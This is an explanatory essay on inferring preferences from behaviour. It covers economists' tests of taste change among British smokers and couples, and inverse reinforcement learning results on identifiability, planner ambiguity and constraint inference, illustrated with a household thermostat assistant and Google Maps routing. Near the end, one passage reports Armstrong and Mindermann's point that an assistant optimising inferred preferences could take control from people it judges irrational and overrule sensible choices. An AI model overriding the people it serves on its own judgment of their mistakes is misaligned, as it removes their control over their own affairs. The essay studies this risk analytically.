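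The failure shows that something in the claim is wrong, but not what. Jacobs stresses that such a test can only examine stability and rationality together. The person may have changed tastes, chosen carelessly, or been affected by something the economist left out, such as a doctor's warning.

If tastes did change, it is possible to work out the least they could have changed by. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, write utility as

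u = v(tobacco, other goods) + α·tobacco

where v stays the same and α shifts from year to year. Dividing α by the marginal utility of money gives what they call the *taste wedge*, the change in what the person would pay for one more unit of tobacco. Someone with a wedge of −1 who faces a price of 1 behaves as if tobacco cost 2 and their tastes had never changed. Adams and colleagues compare the wedge to a tax.

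In the example, −1 is the smallest wedge that removes the contradiction. If tobacco had cost 2 in year 2, both baskets would have cost 20, so choosing one would no longer show that it was strictly better. But the economist could equally assume that the taste for other goods had grown, so that the person treated them as costing 1 instead of 2. Both baskets would then have cost 10, which also removes the contradiction. The purchases don't show which taste changed. Adams and colleagues chose tobacco because they had other evidence that people had turned against it.

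They also proved that if a person buys a different amount of tobacco in every period, changes in the taste for tobacco alone can explain *any* set of purchases, which limits what such an exercise can show. The proof raises the imaginary price of tobacco until the comparison between any two baskets depends only on which contains more tobacco. The baskets can then be ranked by their tobacco, and this ranking is always consistent. The reasoning comes from Varian's theorem, in the case where the researcher knows the quantity bought of every good but not the price of one of them.

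Fitting the data with changing tastes is therefore no evidence that tastes changed, but how large the changes have to be, and for whom, can be informative. The data can still refute the model if someone buys the same amount of tobacco, such as none, in several periods. A changing taste for tobacco can't explain changes in their other purchases across those periods, so those purchases have to pass GARP by themselves.

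A minimum of zero wouldn't prove that tastes were stable either. Suppose the year 2 prices had been 2 for tobacco and 1 for other goods, and the person had again bought 2 and 8. They would have spent 12, too little to buy the year 1 basket, which would have cost 16. The higher price could explain the whole fall in smoking, even if the person had come to hate tobacco. The method attributes as much of the change as it can to prices and only the rest to taste.

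### British smokers from 1980 to 2000

Adams and colleagues applied the method to Britain, where tobacco became much more expensive relative to other everyday goods between 1980 and 2000. They used every second year of an annual survey of about 7,000 households, and studied people who were 25 to 35 in 1980. They separated those who had left school by 15, then the minimum leaving age, from those who had stayed longer.

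Because the survey covered different people each year, Adams and colleagues could not follow individual smokers. Instead, they ranked the people in each education group by the share of their spending that went on tobacco, and followed three positions in the ranking, which they called light, moderate and heavy smokers. This method assumes that people keep their places in the ranking as tastes and prices change.

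Rising incomes created another difficulty. People who get richer every year can afford all their old baskets but could not have afforded the new ones earlier, so their purchases rarely contradict each other. Jacobs gives this as one reason early consumption studies seldom found violations of revealed preference. Adams and colleagues therefore estimated what each group would have bought with just enough money to afford its previous basket. In the two-year example, that means giving the person 14 in year 2 instead of 18. The table shows the estimated share of spending on tobacco at those budgets.

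| | Left school by 15: 1980 | 2000 | Stayed longer: 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light smokers | 6.7% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Moderate smokers | 8.3% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Heavy smokers | 10.7% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 2.5% |

Adams and colleagues concluded that higher prices alone could not explain the fall in smoking in any group. The evidence for this is weakest among heavy smokers with less education, whose wedge was not significantly different from zero in several years. The more educated had a significantly more negative wedge among light and moderate smokers, but not among heavy smokers.

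The wedge measures each group against heavy smokers with less education in 1980, so part of it reflects lasting differences between people rather than changes over time. It also includes every influence on smoking apart from prices and budgets, such as disapproval from friends, rules at work and habit. Adams and colleagues used two-year gaps to give habits time to weaken, but if habits did not weaken enough, Stigler and Becker's consumption capital would show up as taste. Adams and colleagues suggest that heavy smokers changed least because nicotine addiction has a genetic basis. Another possible reason is that years of heavy smoking had depleted their stock of consumption capital.

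Drinking could also matter if people enjoy cigarettes more with alcohol. Adams and colleagues therefore left out light smokers and repeated the analysis separately for people who spent more and less than the median share on alcohol. More educated people had generally moved further away from tobacco in these groups too, but the difference was significant only among moderate smokers who drank little. Heavy smokers who also drank heavily had hardly changed, whatever their education. In their conclusion, Adams and colleagues make the stronger claim that this was the only group without a difference by education. They thought the group's lack of change was a reason to restrict smoking in pubs.

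### Whether health news changes tastes or beliefs

Adams and colleagues suggest that people turned away from tobacco partly because they learned what it does to their health. In a 1984 survey, 25.8% of people believed that smoking causes heart disease. In another survey in 1996, 80.6% did. Among the more educated, the share rose from 45.2% to 83.3%, and among the less educated from 39.8% to 72.4%. (Both groups' figures for 1984 are above the overall one, so they presumably cover a narrower set of people.)

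These figures only weakly support a link with education. The less educated learned almost as much, with a rise of 33 percentage points compared with 38 among the more educated. The figures also don't show what heavy smokers in either group believed. Adams and colleagues left a formal test for later work.

Even if health news explains the wedge, "taste" may be the wrong word for what changed. Suppose a smoker gets 10 worth of enjoyment from a packet of cigarettes and, if smoking causes heart disease, suffers harm they value at 8. If they think there is a one in four chance that it does, a packet is worth 10 − 2 = 8 to them. If they come to think the chance is four in five, a packet is worth 10 − 6.4 = 3.6, and at a price of 5 they stop buying. They now rank *packets* lower relative to money, although they still rank pleasure, money and heart disease as they did before. Adams and colleagues'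 method would record a wedge of −4.4.

The wedge would be the same if the person still thought the chance was one in four but now valued the harm at 25.6, perhaps because they had children. In that case their preferences would have changed. To tell a change in preferences from a change in beliefs, a researcher could ask people what they believe or look at what else they do. Someone who has come to care more about their heart has a new reason to exercise and change their diet, whereas someone who has only learned about tobacco does not.

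Strohmaier and Messerli call the preference change that comes from learning about tobacco *derived*. In the same way, someone who learns that the lottery ticket in your left hand is the winning one comes to prefer it to the ticket in your right, but they wanted to win all along. A *fundamental* preference doesn't rest on any other preference. Stigler and Becker would treat the news as part of how people produce health, where it raises the shadow price of smoking. Economists and philosophers can therefore describe the same smoker as having new tastes if they rank packets of cigarettes, new beliefs if they rank lives with and without heart disease, or new prices if they rank the commodities people make from what they buy.

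Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, describes three models that allow progressively more to change. In one, only a person's information changes, as when a smoker reads about a new study. In another, their prior beliefs can change too, which might describe a smoker who stops trusting the tobacco industry's experts. The most general model also lets their fundamental desires change.

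News can also change a fundamental preference, so learning something doesn't prove that only beliefs changed. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses all interest in company after learning by letter that someone they love has died. The letter causes the change but gives them no reason to think that parties are less fun than they had believed. Similarly, a smoker whose brother dies of heart disease may learn nothing new about the risks and still be unable to enjoy a cigarette.

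Binmore's principle would exclude such cases, because he counts a preference as intrinsic only if nothing the person could learn would change it. Strohmaier and Messerli quote a 2017 book in which Bradley doubts that people have intrinsic preferences. Even a preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry depends on beliefs, and most people would stop wanting to be rich if they thought envious neighbours would kill them for it.

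If the wedge comes from beliefs, a public health warning can reduce smoking only among people who don't yet know about the danger, and most people knew by 1996. Smokers who already know would stop only if they cared more about their health, or if smoking became more expensive or less convenient. Higher taxes would also take a good deal of money from people who kept smoking.

### Single people and couples

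Economists have also tested whether people have the same preferences when they live alone as when they live with a partner. Surveys usually record what a couple buys but not who consumes it, so many studies assume that each partner ranks goods as a single person would. *It's complicated* (Hubner 2026) tests that assumption without data on what each partner consumes or on people who marry or divorce.

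Hubner supposes that the man and woman in a couple have the same preferences as a particular single man and single woman, as revealed by the single people's purchases, and then checks whether the couple's purchases at different prices would still make sense as a joint decision. If neither single person cares for tobacco but the couple buys it, at least one partner must have different preferences from their single counterpart. One such mismatch doesn't refute stable preferences, because another pair of single people might fit the couple better.

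The test therefore considers everyone together. If partners have the same preferences as single people, matches that fit must be enough to explain the purchases of all the couples, single men and single women. There must be enough single people of each kind to correspond to the partners. Hubner rejects the assumption that partners and single people have the same preferences in household data from the Netherlands, Russia and Spain.

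The result doesn't show that moving in together changes anyone. Some kinds of people may seldom stay single for long, leaving too few of them among single people to match. Hubner allows for people choosing partners by their characteristics, but the test still depends on assumptions about how they choose. It also assumes that couples make consistent joint decisions, so it has the same limitation as other joint tests of stability and rationality.

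Even if living together changes what people want to buy, one wider ranking could still cover both living alone and living with a partner. Cooking a proper dinner may be worth more to someone who has company, just as ice cream is worth more on a hot day. Having a partner would then be a circumstance that changes conditional preferences over goods.

That possibility doesn't help economists who use single people's purchases to work out what each member of a couple wants. Browning and colleagues made the assumption Hubner rejects when they asked how much money a widow would need to live as well as she did as a wife. If she ranks goods differently once she lives alone, the amount that would leave her as well off by her old ranking may be too much or too little by her new one.

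## What an artificial agent can infer from behaviour in given conditions

Suppose a household assistant program spends a year recording the temperature each day and how many ice creams a person buys. The household then lets it control the thermostat. The right setting depends on whether the person would rather be hot or cold, but the person never had that choice during the year because the weather set the temperature.

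Inferring what someone wants from what they do is the aim of *inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning. The control theorist Kalman raised a version of the problem in 1964, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the machine-learning version formally in 2000. Researchers usually describe the person's situation as a *Markov decision process*, which has five parts:

- A *state* is the situation the person is in, here a hot day (30°C) or a cold one (10°C).
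- An *action* is what they do, here buying one ice cream or three.
- *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state, given today's state and action. Here tomorrow is equally likely to be hot or cold, whatever the person buys.
- The *discount factor*, β, measures the person's patience, as before. Here it is 0.9 a day.
- The *reward function*, r(s, a), takes the place of the preference function and gives a number to each action a in each state s.

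The person tries to maximise their total expected reward, counting tomorrow's reward at β times its value, the next day's at β², and so on. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and searches for the best actions, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards from the actions.

### Two reward functions behind one record

Suppose the person is the ice cream buyer from earlier, with 20 to spend. Under the same preference function, U = y + (T/5)·ln x, buying one ice cream gives them a utility of 18 on a hot or cold day. Buying three gives them 20.59 on a hot day and 16.20 on a cold one.

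Now let h be any function that gives a number to each state. The reward functions

r(s, a) and r(s, a) + β·E[h(s′) | s, a] − h(s)

lead to the same behaviour. Here s′ is tomorrow's state, and E[h(s′) | s, a] is the average value of h tomorrow, given today's state and action. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this result to work that Ng and colleagues published in 1999.

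In the proof, the added terms cancel from one day to the next. Today's reward gains β·h(s′), and tomorrow's loses h(s′), which discounted to today is β·h(s′). The same happens on every later day, so over a long future only −h(s) for the starting state remains. The person can't change their starting state, so this remaining term doesn't change how plans rank.

Suppose h is 55 for a hot day and 45 for a cold one. Tomorrow's average h is 50, and 0.9 times 50 is 45. The added term is therefore 45 − 55 = −10 on a hot day and 45 − 45 = 0 on a cold one.

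| | One ice cream | Three ice creams | One, with the added term | Three, with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot day | 18 | 20.59 | 8 | 10.59 |
| Cold day | 18 | 16.20 | 18 | 16.20 |

The person buys three ice creams on hot days and one on cold days with or without the added term, so the assistant can't tell from its records whether the person minds the heat. The term g(T) couldn't be inferred from purchases for the same reason. Any other gap between the two values of h would fit the records as well as the gap of 10 does.

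Once the assistant controls the temperature, the two functions lead to different actions. Without the added term, a hot day is worth 20.59 and a cold one 18, so the assistant should keep the home hot. The added term lowers the value of a hot day to 10.59, in which case the assistant should keep the home cold. Choosing the wrong temperature makes the person worse off by 2.59 a day if they don't mind the heat and by 7.41 a day if they do.

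The two functions stop being equivalent because the figure of −10 depends on the weather being random. If the assistant keeps the home hot, h is 55 both today and tomorrow, and the formula gives 0.9 × 55 − 55 = −5.5. An assistant that recalculated the term for the thermostat would again get the same recommendation from both functions. But if the person really dislikes heat by 10 a day, installing a thermostat doesn't reduce that dislike.

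Robots can run into the same problem when their bodies change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) that disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. The ant failed completely under a learned reward that depended on its original body. Another method tried to separate the reward from the effects of the body, and the ant developed a new crawling gait under that reward. The proof that this separation works covers only rewards that don't depend on the action, in worlds where chance plays no part.

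When actions affect tomorrow's state, h can also shift value between an action and its results. Someone who exercises every day may enjoy it, or may put up with it to be fit. Let h be 10 when they are fit and 0 when they aren't, and suppose that exercise today guarantees fitness tomorrow. The formula then adds 9 to the reward for exercising and subtracts 10 from the reward on every day they are fit. Their behaviour stays the same, but an assistant that could make them fit without exercise would need to know which reward function was right.

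### Homes with and without a thermostat

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much one record of behaviour leaves undetermined about a person's rewards. They assume that people choose better actions more often but not always. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q/σ), where Q is the action's reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and σ sets how erratic the person's choices are. Researchers call this *entropy regularisation*. With σ equal to 1, the ice cream buyer buys three on 93% of hot days and one on 86% of cold days.

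A person's occasional departures from their best action are useful because they show *how much* better one action is than another. If the person always took their best action, the assistant would learn only which action was best, and even a reward of zero for everything would fit their behaviour.

Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can assign any long-run value to each state and find exactly one reward function that fits both those values and the observed behaviour. One record of behaviour therefore leaves as many free numbers as there are states. The ice cream example has four rewards, one for each action in each state, and two observed frequencies, so two numbers remain free. One is a constant added to every reward, which changes no decision, and the other is how much the person minds the heat.

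To identify a reward function, an artificial agent can observe people who share it in two environments. If the environments differ enough, only one reward function fits the behaviour in both, apart from a constant added to every reward. The environments can differ in their transition probabilities or in how heavily the people discount the future.

In the household example, suppose two homes each have a dial that the person sets every day to "hot" or "cold". The dial sets tomorrow's temperature in one home but is disconnected in the other, where the weather decides. If the dial works, a person with the original rewards sets it to hot on about 91% of days, while a person who loses 10 on every hot day does so about once in 850 days, so the assistant can now tell them apart.

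Behaviour in the home with the disconnected dial shows whether the person likes turning a dial to "cold" for its own sake. More generally, a false reward function fits both records only if its added term fits both homes. The term can't depend on the dial's setting where the dial does nothing, but it must depend on the setting where the dial works, unless h is the same for hot and cold, so only a constant meets both requirements.

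Cao and colleagues state the general condition in a form that is hard to check. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland, Viano and colleagues turned it into a test of the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors. The rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. For two states, the rank must be 3. The pair of homes with and without a working thermostat gives 3. Two homes without a working thermostat give at most 2, even if one is in Oslo and the other in Singapore.

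Observing more homes without a thermostat wouldn't help an assistant learn how much people dislike heat. Rolland and colleagues proved that if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the person's actions and the rest of the state, no number of observed people or environments is enough to identify the reward function. The assistant would learn more from one person with a thermostat than from a million ice cream buyers without one.

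A person with a working thermostat still cannot control the outdoor temperature, so the assistant may never learn how much they mind a heatwave outside. This does no harm as long as the assistant controls only the indoor temperature.

Rolland and colleagues tested this distinction on a simulated grid of 100 squares, where wind from a random direction pushed the agent one extra step each turn. They could not identify the true reward function however many agents they observed. But once they had observed four agents under different wind patterns, the reward function they recovered also led to the best behaviour under a new pattern. They suspect that four were enough because the wind could blow in four directions. In the same way, the assistant can predict ice cream purchases in a hotter climate without knowing whether the person likes the heat, which it needs to know only when someone can choose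 the temperature.

### Conditions on the two-home remedy

Comparing the two homes requires that the people in them have the same reward function. If they are different people, the one with the thermostat may have bought it because they mind the heat more than most. Observing one person before and after a thermostat is installed would be safer, and Rolland and colleagues suggest studying people whose environments change over time. The assistant could arrange this by letting the person work the thermostat for a few weeks before taking over.

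That still assumes that the person's preferences didn't change. Someone who gets used to a cool home may come to dislike heat more. The assistant couldn't detect this from the two records, because the behaviour without the thermostat fits any degree of dislike. It would find a reward function that fits both periods and wrongly conclude that the person had always disliked heat this much. The mistake does little harm when the assistant runs the thermostat today, but it would lead the assistant to misjudge how well off the person was in earlier summers.

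The assistant and the person must also both know the transition probabilities. Someone who wrongly believes their thermostat is broken has no reason to touch it, however much they hate the heat. An assistant that assumed they knew it worked would conclude that they didn't mind the heat. Economists call the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities *rational expectations*.

When the rewards are known, an observer can instead infer beliefs from behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues, who worked out what professional tennis players believe about how their choice of serve affects their chance of winning a game. They could do this because they assumed a win is worth 1 to the server and a loss 0. If they had known neither the rewards nor the beliefs, they would have faced the same difficulty as the assistant with the apparently indifferent thermostat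 owner.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data. Suppose the thermostat is so weak that setting it to hot raises the chance that tomorrow is hot from 50% to only 51%, and setting it to cold lowers the chance to 49%. The two homes still pass the test. But the person who doesn't mind the heat would choose "hot" on 51.1% of days, and the person who minds it would choose "hot" on 46.6%. The assistant would need well over a year of daily records to tell them apart with any confidence. Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can also make the rank test give the wrong result, so Rolland and colleagues derived a version with a margin for error.

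### What econometricians assume instead

Economists have their own version of inverse reinforcement learning, called *dynamic discrete choice*. Rawat and Rust show that the two fields developed separately and arrived at nearly the same mathematics, but interpret it differently. For example, they explain in different ways why the ice cream buyer buys only one on about one hot day in 14. In the machine-learning version, people put some value on varying what they do. In the economic version, they always choose what is best for them that day, but what is best depends partly on things the researcher can't see, such as a toothache. If these hidden influences follow a particular probability distribution, both versions predict the same frequencies.

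Economists, much like the assistant, want to know people's preferences so that they can predict what will happen under conditions nobody has yet observed. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little to show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car buyers' preferences and used them to simulate other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would benefit most people, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

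Economists often get a single answer from one environment by assuming they know the reward for one action, called an *anchor*, in every state. Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in a study of serial fiction readers by setting the reward for giving up on a story to zero. This is a fairly natural assumption, since someone who stops reading gets nothing more from the story.

An anchor is much riskier for the thermostat. If the assistant assumes that buying one ice cream is worth 18 in any weather, it recovers the original reward function exactly and heats the home to 30°C, because ice cream is more enjoyable in the heat. But the anchor assumes that heat does not matter to someone who buys one ice cream, so the purchase records were not used to determine whether the person minds it. The model would fit every purchase perfectly even if they did. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor can lead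 to wrong predictions under new conditions even though the model fits past behaviour.

Assumptions about the form of the reward function can serve the same purpose with less risk. If the assistant assumes only that nobody cares about the position of a dial for its own sake, it no longer needs the home with the disconnected dial. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. They couldn't identify the firm's reward function in general, but when they assumed it was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, they could recover the weights exactly.

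### When the way of planning is unknown

All these results assume that the assistant knows how the person gets from wants to actions. Real people forget things, misjudge the future and put off unpleasant tasks. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the observer doesn't know in advance how rational the person is. The paper represents the link between wants and actions as a *planner*, a function that takes a reward function and returns behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

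Any reward function fits any behaviour if the assistant chooses the right planner, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always return the behaviour the assistant saw. The table shows four explanations for why a person nearly always sets a working thermostat to cold, and what each would lead the assistant to do.

| What the person wants | How they plan | What the assistant should do |
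|---|---|---|
| To be cool | Well | Keep the home cold |
| To be hot | They always do what serves them worst | Keep the home hot |
| Nothing | They follow fixed habits | Anything, since nothing matters to them |
| To do exactly what they already do | They do what is most rewarding at each moment | Leave the thermostat to them |

Observing behaviour in a second home doesn't distinguish a sensible person from someone who wants the opposite and always chooses the actions that least satisfy those wants, because the two behave the same in every home. The theorem of Cao and colleagues can't separate them, since it identifies the reward function only when the planner is already known.

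The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann's introduction describes it as "near-maximal" regret, where regret is the gap between the best outcome for the person and the one they get. The result they then state, from Everitt and colleagues (2017), is somewhat weaker. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible. For example, suppose the person might want either hot or cold, and each day at the wrong temperature adds 10 to the regret. An assistant that tosses a coin each day has an average daily regret of 5, whichever the person wants. An assistant that favours one temperature averages more than 5 if the person wants the other.

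A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, since a person who always acts against their own interests seems far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. They argued that this measure doesn't favour the sensible explanation:

1. Any explanation that fits can generate the person's behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
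2. Given a program for the behaviour, a few extra lines produce the explanation in which the person wants nothing and follows habits. A few lines also produce the one in which they want to do exactly what they do. Both are therefore close to the shortest possible.
3. A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is, so it is probably longer.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes hardly any extra code, so the explanation in which the person wants the opposite is about as short as the sensible one.

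The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that judgements of rationality vary. In Slovic and Tversky (1974), for instance, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If we can't tell from a person's behaviour which of their choices were mistakes, an explanation that identifies the mistakes must contain extra information.

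The word "about" in the fourth step also needs care. If each extra bit of code halves an explanation's probability, 10 extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely, which an assistant could reasonably treat as decisive. But a program that picks the lowest score needn't be longer than one that picks the highest, so there is no reason to expect the sensible explanation to have such an advantage. Armstrong and Mindermann also found that penalising programs that take longer to run doesn't remove the problem.

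Looking at how a person decides could reveal more than looking at what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, he seems very confident, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confidence, that his is better. An observer could tell which if they could see whether she was working out the odds or studying Bob's face. To see this in her brain, however, the observer would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

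### Assumptions that help and assumptions that mislead

People constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and they often agree. Behaviour alone can't support these judgements, so people must share some assumptions about one another. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions of this kind, together with enough data, will let a machine infer the rest.

A modest assumption rules out much of the table. If the assistant assumes that people serve their own interests better than they would by choosing at random, it can reject both the person who plans backwards and the person who wants nothing. If it also assumes that people care about things like comfort and money, rather than about repeating their own behaviour, only the person who wants to be cool remains.

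An assistant that assumes projection bias can sometimes infer what a person truly values without knowing how strong the bias is. Suppose it knows that the convertible buyer from the earlier example valued the car at 70.6 on sunny days, which make up 30% of all days, and at 52.6 on cloudy ones. The weighted average, 0.3 × 70.6 + 0.7 × 52.6, is 58, the car's true worth to the buyer. This works for any strength of projection bias because the sunny-day and cloudy-day errors cancel when weighted by how often each kind of day occurs. But the assistant has to be right about the kind of error. If the buyer misjudges the car only on sunny days, its true worth to them is 52.6.

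*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse and Abate (2024), studies what happens when an observer's assumptions about human behaviour are wrong. They argue that every practical model of human behaviour will be somewhat wrong, because a complete one would have to answer many of the main questions of psychology. They derive conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before an observer draws false conclusions about the reward function.

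Researchers have tried to make models of behaviour more realistic, for example by allowing for impatience that is strongest in the short run. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) showing that a wrong model of behaviour could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that a more accurate model reduced them. This supports the hope that a partly correct account of people's mistakes is better than none. Shah and colleagues (2019) instead tried to have a program learn the model of behaviour from data, but met significant practical difficulties.

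How the assistant explains a person's choices also affects how much control it leaves them. If it treats a person's thermostat setting as a mistake, it has a reason to change the setting. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that served people's preferences as well as possible would take control away from anyone who acts irrationally. An assistant that is wrong about which choices are mistakes could therefore overrule a person whose choices were sensible.

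An artificial agent can also be wrong about what the person was able to choose. According to Skalse and Abate, Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that a mistake about the available options can have catastrophic effects on the inferred reward. For example, a pensioner might keep their living room at 15°C because they can't afford more fuel. An assistant told about the heater but not the pensioner's budget would infer that they like a cold room. If a relative then took over the fuel bill and let the assistant run the heating, it would keep the room at 15°C.

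## Learning values from records that mix conditions

Google has used inverse reinforcement learning to recommend routes in Google Maps, learning from the routes people took on earlier trips. Those people had different tastes, but they also faced different traffic, weather and road closures. A program that attributes every choice to taste can mistake a constraint for a preference, as the assistant did when it left the pensioner in a cold room.

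### Routes in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, fitted rewards to trips by people using the app for directions. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning. The study trained on about 110 million routes and tested on 10 million from different dates in the same two weeks. The average drive took 13 minutes and covered about 100 road segments. The data on each segment included its length, surface, speed limit, road type and expected travel time.

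The program gives each segment a cost, which is a negative reward, and adds these up to get the cost of a route. It starts from expected travel times plus penalties that people had tuned by hand for such things as U-turns and unpaved roads. It then adjusts the costs by repeating three steps:

1. For each recorded trip, it uses the current costs to predict how likely each route between the same two points is.
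2. It compares the roads in these predictions with the roads the driver took.
3. It lowers the cost of roads that drivers used more than predicted and raises the cost of roads they used less.

In the best-known version, called *maximum entropy*, the probability of a route is proportional to e^(−cost). If two routes cost 10 and 11, 73% of drivers should take the first. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes it as the most random model that matches the averages in the record. Barnes and colleagues used this model only for the next ten segments and assumed that drivers take the best route after that. Training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy, and the recommendations were slightly more accurate.

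A recommendation counted as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route. The share of correct recommendations rose from 42.8% to 49.6% for car journeys worldwide, and from 44.8% to 55.6% for two-wheelers such as mopeds in the test cities. Barnes and colleagues report these as relative improvements of 15.9% and 24.1%. Google also tried the model on live users. The blog post *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) mentions "intuitive wins" from these trials but gives no figures.

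A program can recommend better routes without having learned people's tastes. In the test cities, routes chosen with hand-tuned road weights matched 42.7% of drives. A neural network that used only general features, such as surface and road type, raised this to 46.3%. Adding a separate number for every road segment raised it to 50.3%. Those numbers can reflect anything that makes drivers use or avoid a particular road, and they can also compensate for mistakes in the map.

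In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is almost never closed. Drivers used the road, so the program gave it a large positive reward. In Spokane, the map showed a road as open to cars although flexible posts blocked it, and the program gave it a large negative reward. Drivers need not like the gate or dislike the posts for this to happen. These rewards work as well as a corrected map would for recommending a route tomorrow. But if Spokane removed the posts, the program would keep steering drivers away from the road until it had learned from new trips.

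A third example, a road in Syracuse that is occasionally closed, is harder to fix with a single number. The program learned to favour the road because drivers normally get through. The reward is an average over open and closed days, so the program recommends the road even when it is closed.

Traffic and weather can cause the same problem. Barnes and colleagues used travel times estimated from past traffic, which don't reflect a jam on the day, and they don't list weather among the features. Suppose drivers take the bypass on 90% of dry days but only 10% of wet days, because it floods, and one day in five is wet. Overall, they take it 74% of the time. A program without weather data will always recommend the bypass and be right 74% of the time, while one with that data could be right 90% of the time. If the program learned a false preference from two weeks of unusual weather, testing it on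 other dates in those weeks wouldn't reveal the error.

Vehicle limits can also look like drivers' preferences. Barnes and colleagues trained separate models for cars and two-wheelers, which prevents the largest confusion of this kind. But if the driver of a tall van uses the ordinary driving directions and takes a longer route to avoid a low bridge, the trip still counts as evidence that drivers dislike the bridge.

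They also trained separate models for different regions and found that each did worse elsewhere, which they attribute to local preferences. Local conditions could explain some of the difference. If unpaved roads are firm in one region and muddy in another, drivers with the same tastes will avoid them only in the muddy region.

The people on these trips were also receiving directions. If many of them followed the suggested route without thinking, the record partly reflects what Google Maps recommended. Barnes and colleagues removed poor-quality trips but accept that the program will still learn some rewards that people don't have.

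### When nobody takes an action

The route program takes the open roads as given and infers how much drivers like them. *Constraint inference* instead takes the person's rewards as given and infers what they could not or must not do. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) counts both legal and physical limits as constraints. For example, a speed limit might keep a car from exceeding 100 km/h, or a weak engine might keep it from accelerating quickly.

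Suppose someone can walk to work over a bridge, through a park or past the station, and the rewards for these routes, based on time alone, are −1, −2 and −3. The maximum entropy rule predicts that they will take the bridge on 67% of trips, the park on 24% and the station route on 9%. But they go through the park on all ten trips.

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm searches for the ban that rules out the most predicted behaviour without ruling out anything the person did. Here it selects a ban on the bridge. There was only about a 1 in 57,000 chance that the person would avoid an open bridge ten times in a row. The rule predicts the park on 73% of trips when the bridge is closed.

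The algorithm then tests a ban on the station road as well, which would make the park certain. It measures how much each ban improves the fit and stops when the improvement falls below a threshold. Banning the bridge improves the fit by 1.09 and banning the station road improves it by 0.31. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their main tests, at which the algorithm would ban both. At a threshold of 0.5, it would ban only the bridge. The researcher has to choose the threshold, because ten trips aren't enough to show which is right. Lowering it produces more false bans but misses fewer real ones.

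A strong dislike would explain the walks almost as well. If the person is afraid of heights and crossing the bridge lowers their reward by an extra 5, they would use it on only 1.3% of trips and have an 88% chance of avoiding it ten times in a row. The algorithm does not test this explanation, because it takes the rewards as given. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) confirms that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. It says that researchers therefore generally assume the rewards can be observed and look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the record.

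Something also has to stop the algorithm from concluding that everything the person didn't do was forbidden. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that penalises larger sets of constraints, but the researcher still has to choose the size of the penalty. Scobee and Sastry treat every constraint they consider as equally likely before seeing the data, as does *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which builds on their work. A person, though, would guess that a driver is more likely to be barred from a bus lane than from turning left. Scobee and Sastry suggest using such knowledge to limit the list of possible constraints.

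Some bans have no visible effect on behaviour. In one test, simulated agents crossed a grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and the rules forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. The algorithm missed this ban after 100 journeys because agents heading right would rarely move that way anyway. Similarly, a record of someone's orders can't reveal an oyster allergy if they wouldn't order oysters anyway.

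Scobee and Sastry's best evidence comes from a test in which they knew how people behaved before the constraint existed. They first learned rewards from people walking across an empty floor, then put an obstacle there and recorded 16 volunteers. Their algorithm correctly identified a central obstacle but also included three squares that weren't part of it. People had been willing to cross that part of the floor when it was empty, so a longstanding dislike of it couldn't explain why the volunteers went round. But the method can't show whether they were unable to cross the obstacle or just preferred to avoid it.

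It also fails if anyone breaks the rule. One walk over the bridge rules out a ban on the bridge, even if the person climbed a barrier to get there. A penalty is more realistic in this respect, because it makes an action rare but not impossible.

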